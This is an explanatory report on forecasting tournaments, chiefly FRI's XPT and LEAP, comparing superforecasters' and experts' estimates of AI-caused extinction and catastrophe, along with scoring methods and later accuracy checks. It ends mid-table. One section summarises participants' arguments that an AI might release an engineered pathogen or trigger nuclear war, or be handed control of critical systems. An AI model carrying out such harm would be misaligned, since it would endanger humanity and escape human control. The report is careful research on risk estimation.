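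For questions up to 2030, FRI set aside part of its grant to pay forecasters using a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. For 2050 and 2100, it asked each person for their own forecast, then asked them to predict the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. It paid only for these predictions. The medians of 3% and 0.38% come from the unpaid forecasts, which Karger says were the main focus of the XPT report.

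Paying only for the predictions left participants free to report their own views honestly but gave them little financial reason to work hard on those views. Anyone trying to predict the other group still had to study much of the same evidence.

Teammates voted on the prizes for persuasion, a simpler method than the accuracy-based formula that Karger and colleagues had proposed before the tournament. Teammates can vote without waiting for an outcome, but they may vote for an argument that made their forecasts worse.

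### The forecasts for 2100

The table shows the final medians. For AI and nuclear war, the expert column includes only specialists in that field, but for the totals it includes all the experts. Karger gives rounded nuclear figures, so their ratio is approximate.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
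| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.43 | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |

AI has the widest gap of the individual causes in the table. The figures for individual causes need not add up to the totals, because the table leaves out some causes, the expert groups differ, and medians do not generally sum to the median of the total.

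The two groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes, such as asteroid strikes and solar flares. This agreement counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might be more worried than superforecasters about everything. It is weaker evidence about how either group handles new risks. Both groups could look up a rough frequency for asteroid strikes, based on the geological record, but no such record exists for AI.

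*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters saw a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with only about one in sixty nuclear ones.

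Their median forecast for AI-caused extinction was 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. So more than nine-tenths of their 0.38% falls in the second half of the century.

FRI kept questions about biological risk out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it, because its funders were concerned about information hazards. A detailed discussion of how pathogens might kill large numbers of people could help someone to do it. Six of the 14 biosecurity experts worked on health security, and the others came from areas such as technology policy and computational biology. The biological risk forecasts never went through the team debates, so they are closer to ordinary survey responses than the AI forecasts are.

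People who gave a high forecast for one risk tended to give high forecasts for the others. Karger sees two possible reasons. Some people may be optimists or pessimists about everything, or they may think the risks are connected, for instance because better AI would make it easier to build biological weapons. He thinks it is impossible to tell these apart from the XPT forecasts.

### Three ways to measure the gap on AI extinction

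In percentage points, the gap is 3 − 0.38 = 2.62. As a ratio, it is 3/0.38, or about 7.9.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The experts' odds are 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309 and the superforecasters' are 0.0038/0.9962 = 0.00381, so the odds ratio is about 8.1. For rare events, the odds ratio is always close to the ratio of the probabilities, because the chance that the event does not happen is near 1 for both groups. For more likely events the two can differ greatly. For example, forecasts of 50% and 90% have a probability ratio of 1.8 and an odds ratio of 9.

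Which measure matters depends on the decision. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth. With a world population of eight billion, the policy would save 24 million lives on average by the experts' median forecast and about 3 million by the superforecasters', so the estimated benefit also differs eightfold. A government that wanted to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would care more about the levels. If the experts' 12% forecast is right, it would have to cut the risk by more than half, but if the superforecasters' 2.13% forecast is right, it would already have met its goal.

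Karger recommends that anyone using the forecasts try both groups' numbers. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't matter much which group is right. Clancy did this in his study of scientific research and found that many of his results depended on which group's numbers he used.

### What the teams argued about AI

FRI's analysts read the discussions and summarized the main arguments. More worried participants expected AI to keep improving quickly. They doubted that developers would solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act in line with human values. They also thought people would hand AI control over critical systems because it would be much more efficient. Less worried participants expected progress to slow, or expected regulation and caution to keep dangerous systems out of use. Some pointed out that enthusiasts had wrongly predicted human-level AI for decades.

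Several teams also argued about the logistics of an AI causing extinction, which the XPT defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that around 10,000 people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another compared such people to raccoons, which humans have never tried to wipe out because raccoons pose no threat. Participants on the other side replied that an AI might release an engineered pathogen, or that armed forces might rely on AI they did not understand and accidentally start a nuclear war.

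The argument about remote survivors explains only a small part of the gap. Dividing the median extinction forecasts by the median catastrophe forecasts implies that AI experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters gave it about 18%. If the superforecasters had used 25%, their extinction forecast would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. This calculation is rough because the ratio of two medians is not the median of the forecasters' individual ratios, but the difference is large enough that a more exact method would probably give the same answer.

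### Closer forecasts of AI progress

The two groups expected AI to develop at fairly similar speeds.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| Year by which AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
| Cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 | $35 million | $60–65 million |
| Yearly improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
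| Yearly growth in spending on training | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Chance that the world economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |

Most of these figures come from Karger. The two on algorithms and spending growth come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which compares the forecasts with estimates by Epoch, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's ranges were 1.6 to 4.5 times a year for algorithms and 34% to 91% for spending growth. On both measures, the two groups' ranges overlapped, and most or all of each was below Epoch's. An AI expert who feared extinction could therefore have given much the same answer about the next few years as a superforecaster who did not.

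Karger and his colleagues also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. Because the two groups mostly agreed about 2024, the events of that year can do little to show which group is right about 2100, even if one turns out to be slightly more accurate.

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about whether economic growth would reach 15% a year, with the experts' forecast roughly ten times the superforecasters'. Growth that fast would be far beyond anything the world economy has experienced, so this question is about whether AI will transform society, while the others are mostly about how good the technology will become. The superforecasters seem to have expected capable AI to spread slowly and under regulation.

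In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. Participants then answered the same question for "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The first row of the table gives the same respondents' tournament forecasts for comparison.

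| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI and allowing another century reduces the ratio from almost nine to just over two. Much of the gap for 2100 may therefore come from different views about whether very powerful AI will arrive and how long it will take to do harm. The comparison is not exact, because the survey did not define extinction or specify that AI had to be the cause. The gap in percentage points also grew, from 1.8 points with no assumption to 5 points by 2100 and 4 points by 2200 if AGI arrives.

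The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. They put the chance of extinction at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 0.225% overall, which implies at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. Yet the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060. The same calculation for the experts gives at most 33%, although their median date was 2046. Different definitions probably explain part of this, because "advanced AI" meant passing a list of capability tests, which could happen long before AI replaces all human labor. Combining medians from different questions can also produce contradictions that no participant believed.

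The groups had similar priorities despite their different forecasts. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet. AI received the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion, which put nuclear risk first and AI second. They may have thought that AI risk deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was receiving too little at the time.

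### How far the forecasts moved

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to talk to each other and converge on good forecasts. Whether their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 converged at all depends on the scale used to compare them.

| | Stage 1 | End of tournament | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −50% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −24% |
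| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.62 | −52% |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | −34% |
| Odds ratio | 12.7 | 8.1 | −36% |

The 2.88-point narrowing overstates how far the two sides came together, because the gap between two forecasts shrinks when both fall by the same proportion, even though the ratio between them stays the same. If the experts had lowered their forecast by 24%, as the superforecasters did, they would have ended at 4.56%, and the gap would have been 4.18 points. So nearly half of the narrowing would have occurred without any change in the ratio. The rest comes from the experts' steeper fall.

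Karger saw some convergence in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2050 and of total extinction risk, but called persuasion "largely a wash". The change in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 is statistically significant at the 5% level if every forecast is treated as independent. But team members heard the same arguments and could influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than that test suggests. Karger also thinks news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts.

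Dropout could also have changed the medians, and many more experts than superforecasters left the tournament. Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their minds much, and he considers the final medians representative. But he admits that uneven dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

The survey after the tournament shows how much the median forecast can depend on who is counted. The median tournament forecast was 0.38% among all the superforecasters but 0.225% among the 78 who answered the survey. Leaving out roughly a dozen people lowered the median by about 40%, more than it fell during four months of debate. Counting only the AI experts who answered the survey lowered their median from 3% to 2%. The XPT would therefore have needed a much larger shift in forecasts, or to follow exactly the same people throughout, to show convincingly that the debates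 brought the groups together.

Group medians can also hide changes within the mixed teams, where one person may raise a forecast while another lowers theirs. Karger read many of the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that it was only one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. In others, someone changed their forecast after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. Karger could not measure how common each type was. On the shorter-run questions, too few people had forecast at both the beginning and the end for FRI to tell whether the groups converged. Some participants also complained about careless answers and low engagement.

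### Who was better at predicting the other side

Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts overall on the paid predictions, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than judgment.

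In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower forecasts of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If people who understand others' views are also better at judging the distant future, these results favor the lower forecasts. There is some evidence that such people are more accurate on short-run questions, but none yet for questions about 2050 or 2100.

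The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill. People often assume that others think as they do, and FRI found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. An expert who makes this mistake and puts the risk at 1% will guess a low number for the superforecasters and come close, while one who puts it at 20% will guess too high. The first expert will score better simply because their own opinion is closer to the superforecasters'. The sample is also small, since a fifth of a few dozen AI experts is about half a dozen people.

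### How wording affects very small probabilities

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited through Prolific. Their median forecasts were 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

FRI then resurveyed the same people, first showing them eight or ten events with known low probabilities. For comparison, the chance that an American dies from a lightning strike is about 1 in 300,000. The public's median forecast fell to 1 in 30 million for AI extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI forecast was 600,000 times lower than before, although they had been given no new information about AI. The switch from percentages to odds may have contributed to the drop.

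It is unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. Someone who says 2% may only mean "very unlikely", because few people have practice in telling 2% from one in a million. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But the list may have pulled people toward its lowest numbers. When FRI removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the new lowest number. Their answers showed that they thought extinction was less likely than anything else on the list, but not how much less likely.

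Examples can also improve a forecast. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Estimates for stings, though, can be checked against death records.

The superforecasters and experts got background material on AI that included seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, but they did not get a list of known probabilities. The AI experts' first median of 6% is close to 5%, and one participant suspected that some people had avoided exceeding the best-known high estimates for fear of seeming extreme. But the superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, so the earlier estimates alone cannot explain why the groups differed.

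If seeing a list of rare events lowered both groups' forecasts by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay at eight, but the gap in percentage points could shrink to almost nothing. For example, if both medians fell to a thousandth of their present size, the experts' would be 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, and the superforecasters' would be 0.00038%. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried this experiment with either group.

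## Has either group proved more accurate since 2022?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate on them. Experts did better on AI and worse on clean technology, having expected faster progress than superforecasters in both. Newer surveys suggest that the two groups now hold similar views about how much AI will change society. But neither group appears to have repeated its 2022 forecast of human extinction, so it isn't known whether the eightfold gap still exists.

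### How the forecasts scored

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Some asked for a probability and others for a quantity, such as the price of hydrogen, so the raw errors are in different units. The Forecasting Research Institute reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure a difference against the usual spread of scores. It judged experts on questions in their own field. The percentiles in the table assume that scores follow a bell curve.

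| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate XPT group against the least accurate | 0.18 | the 57th |
| Educated members of the public against the median XPT participant | −1.82 | the 3rd |
| Median of the XPT forecasts against individual participants | about 1 | the 84th |

The difference of 0.18 is not statistically significant. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy more than five times as much as moving from the worst group to the best. Medians help because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but they can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

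FRI also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

These results are less damning than they seem, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If 20 events each have a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0025 on each event that doesn't happen, while a rule of always predicting 0% scores a perfect 0. If one of the 20 happens, the forecaster's total is 0.95 and the rule's is 1, so the forecaster does slightly better. But in any period when none of them happens, the rule does better. For human extinction, the no-change rule would always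 give 0%, and its success so far is no reason to believe that figure.

### Faster AI and slower clean technology

The four AI results that FRI highlighted surprised both groups. Three are results on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is that AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to each result.

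| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Experts were closer than forecasters every time, but they still gave every outcome less than an even chance. Both groups overestimated progress on clean technology.

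| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer here. Their median for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. One explanation for both tables is that the experts knew more about AI. Another is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which helped them in AI, where progress was rapid, and hurt them in clean technology, where it was slow. The results on these six questions fit both explanations.

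Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a separate survey, which asked people to predict scores on five benchmarks related to AI research about a year ahead. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too high on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on tests of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). These forecasters were predicting less far ahead than the XPT's participants and had already seen what ChatGPT could do, whereas the XPT ended a month before its release.

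### What 38 questions can show

The ratios in the AI table measure how strongly each result favors the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. The four results are closely related, because better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and the same advances probably helped with the Olympiad. Multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor if the results were independent, but the odds are only about 2.8 to 1 if the four amount to a single piece of evidence of average strength. The right figure is between these, probably much nearer the lower one.

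Even with a larger set of unrelated questions, the result would depend a lot on chance. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models contestants whose forecasts differ from the true probabilities by random amounts and concludes that 100 questions are too few to show reliably who is more accurate in the long run.

For example, suppose 38 events each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of 9.5. Another forecaster says 30% or 70% at random, scoring 0.09 when the guess is on the right side of 50% and 0.49 when it isn't. This forecaster beats the perfect one by being on the right side at least 23 times, and the chance of that is about 13%. Among 80 such forecasters, about ten would beat the perfect one. With 100 questions, each forecaster's chance falls to about 2%, but one or two of the 80 would still be expected to win.

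Comparing whole groups removes much of this individual luck, but not the luck that a group's members share. If most superforecasters expected slow AI progress for the same reasons, adding more of them would not make the four AI results stronger evidence about their judgment.

FRI also tested whether the most accurate individuals differed from the others in their views of long-run risk. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their median forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a reader cannot settle the dispute by adopting the views of whoever has forecast best since 2022.

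Short-run scores could not show which people were more accurate, partly because those who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about 2024. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

FRI could also have missed a modest correlation between skill and risk forecasts. If only a quarter of the variation in scores on 38 questions reflected lasting skill, a real correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 participants, that is roughly the smallest correlation that reaches significance at the 5% level, so FRI would have had about an even chance of missing it. The scores also combine several subjects. Someone who expected rapid progress everywhere would have done better on the AI questions and worse on the hydrogen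 ones, and their overall score would not show either result.

### Does misjudging AI progress discredit a forecast of extinction?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organization, gives two reasons to discount the superforecasters' views on AI: they lacked expertise in the subject, and their forecasts of growth in the computing power used for training had already proved wrong. The review contrasts them with Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely. In 2023, Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, while 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave it only a 25% chance by 2048. This suggests that good forecasters expect faster progress once they know the subject. But people who already expected fast progress may have chosen to study AI, and Samotsvety answered a year later,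 after ChatGPT was released.

Someone who underestimates AI progress will probably also underestimate the risk of extinction, because AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity before it becomes very powerful. How much this affects the superforecasters' risk estimates depends on what they would say if they were sure powerful AI was coming. In the XPT's follow-up survey, their median for extinction by 2100 rose only about fourfold, to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption.

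Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the superforecasters' timelines were fully corrected. The remaining disagreement is about whether powerful AI would kill nearly everyone, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. A system could win a gold medal in mathematics while companies and governments kept it away from weapons and critical infrastructure. The experts also underestimated progress, so anyone who raises the superforecasters' risk estimate for that reason should raise the experts' estimate too, though by less.

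Critics can reply that the superforecasters' 1% estimate deserves little trust either, because people who failed to foresee what AI would soon be able to do may also fail to foresee how it could cause harm or how hard it would be to control. This worry is reasonable, but the 38 questions don't test it. The results support raising the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, but they don't show that the experts' estimate is right.

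### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that puts new questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing but don't debate in teams. The expert sample is much larger than the XPT's two dozen or so AI specialists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

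FRI repeats some questions, so it can follow the same people over time. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to one of these questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040, rated on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The first two rows of the table give the average answers of the panelists who took part both times, and the other rows give medians from 2026.

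| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected level by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| The same, asked in April and May 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| Year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 70% | 62% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

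Superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. In the XPT, most of the movement had come from the experts. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The definitions differ, since LEAP's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of a human. Still, superforecasters no longer seem more skeptical than experts about the pace of AI.

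Differences among experts are now more striking than those between experts and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. The median expert forecast therefore summarizes the views of people who expect very different futures.

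**Risk forecasts.** The closest that LEAP has come to the XPT's extinction question is in its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

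| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts cannot update the comparison between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because killing a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction and FRI's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question. They do show that the experts see progress and risk as closely linked, since the experts think a rapid advance would make catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. If superforecasters accepted the same multiple and their 0.38% assumed slow progress, rapid progress would raise it to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. The real increase should be smaller, since the 0.38% already allows for some chance of rapid progress.

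The median LEAP expert gives 10% even if progress is rapid, less than the 12% that AI experts in the XPT gave without that assumption. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP recruited more economists and policy staff, and the XPT had an unusually large share of people connected with effective altruism.

Checks on LEAP's own forecasts are still piecemeal. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave, reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts seem to have repeated their mistake from 2022, though this result is interim and therefore weaker evidence than a final one.

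In the fifth wave, FRI also asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ranking of AI systems and people by how well they forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's blog summary left out important detail from the full report. By July 2026, FRI had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two were probably level. On questions drawn from datasets, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list. A short-run forecasting record is a weak reason to trust an estimate of extinction by 2100, whether the estimate comes from an AI system or from superforecasters.

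In a third case, the result depended on the question's wording. On June 12, 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this as a government restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

Wording also caused trouble in the first wave. FRI asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but at first it reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ, since a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid would answer 20% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many panelists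 had probably misread the long and complicated question. FRI corrected its description but maintained that its main findings held. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and using separate questions for scoring.

### Combining 3% and 0.38%

Someone who has to decide now may want a single number for the risk of extinction from AI. The plain average of the two medians is (3% + 0.38%)/2 = 1.69%. The other common method averages the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root. That gives √(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109, or a probability of about 1.1%.

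The plain average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the groups is correct and that each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are estimating the same risk, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. In a world of eight billion people, a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth would save an expected 13.5 million lives or so under the plain average and about 8.6 million under the geometric mean. The table shows how the result changes when one group gets more weight than the other.

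| Weight on experts | Weight on superforecasters | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 75% | 25% | 2.35% | 1.80% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that giving more weight to people with better track records can substantially improve short-run forecasts. How to extend this to long-run questions is still an open problem. The review recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn which types of forecaster predict AI best.

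How much weight each group's forecasts deserve depends on which XPT questions are counted. On all 38, the groups were so close that equal weights seem fair. Someone who counts only the four AI results, treats them as a single piece of evidence and starts with even odds would give the experts a weight of 74%, making the weighted arithmetic average of the two groups' extinction forecasts 2.3%. Treating the four results as independent would raise the experts' weight to 98%. Both calculations assume that the group with the better forecasts of AI progress also has the better forecast of extinction, which the two sides dispute.

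A reader would have a stronger basis for weighting the groups unequally if one had stayed accurate for several years on questions about AI's dangers, such as accidents, misuse or loss of control. Evidence that a group consistently errs in one direction would also help. For example, if AI experts overestimate AI harms as clean-technology experts overestimated carbon capture, a reader could discount their 3%. The number of people in each group is a poor basis for weights, since the XPT's organizers decided how many of each to invite.

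The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They cover whether and when the first publicly known advanced AI has appeared, the share of the US economy made up of software and information services, labor force participation in rich countries, global temperatures, the use of nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies. The results should also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about 2100.

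One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. A reader who began by weighting the two groups equally, and adjusted the weights using only this question, would then move from the plain average of 1.69% to a weighted average of 2.74%. If he does not, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, and the reader's average will fall to 1.63%.

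## Did longer and closer discussion bring the two sides together?

After the XPT, several critics argued that the tournament had not given the two groups a proper chance to persuade each other. FRI's 2023 study gave 22 people a better chance, with better-informed opponents and regular video calls. The two sides ended almost as far apart as they started, although they agreed more about the long-run future than their forecasts for 2100 suggested.

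### What the critics said

Scott Alexander suspected that many XPT participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought some of the "AI experts" might be people who built robot arms. He also doubted that even a smart person could absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues report that other readers instead thought the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

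Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the experts would probably beat random guessing, but maybe not by much. He also admitted that he was unprepared in 2022 to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. FRI says its expert sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but McCluskey worked with only a fraction of the 169 participants and may not have met those researchers.

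Damien Laird, another participant, noticed that his teammates posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. He had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread, and throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, asked for further statistical measures and tests of the XPT results. A study of 22 people could do little about that objection, but it could address the others.

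### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in 2024. Rosenberg and Karger published the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

FRI chose the eleven skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. It looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

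For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and paid for this study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the group's eleven members had strong public records of forecasting short-run events.

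FRI asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week over eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics had more to read, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Skeptics also generally chose to spend more time on their forecasts and explanations.

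Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 might change their forecasts.

FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few others had no moderator. Participants averaged just over three hours each in moderated calls, about a tenth of the time the median concerned participant spent on the project. The moderated calls covered at most about 35 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. This was much more direct contact than the XPT had offered, but most of these pairs still knew each other only through written comments.

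### How the forecasts changed

The table shows each group's forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics' range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
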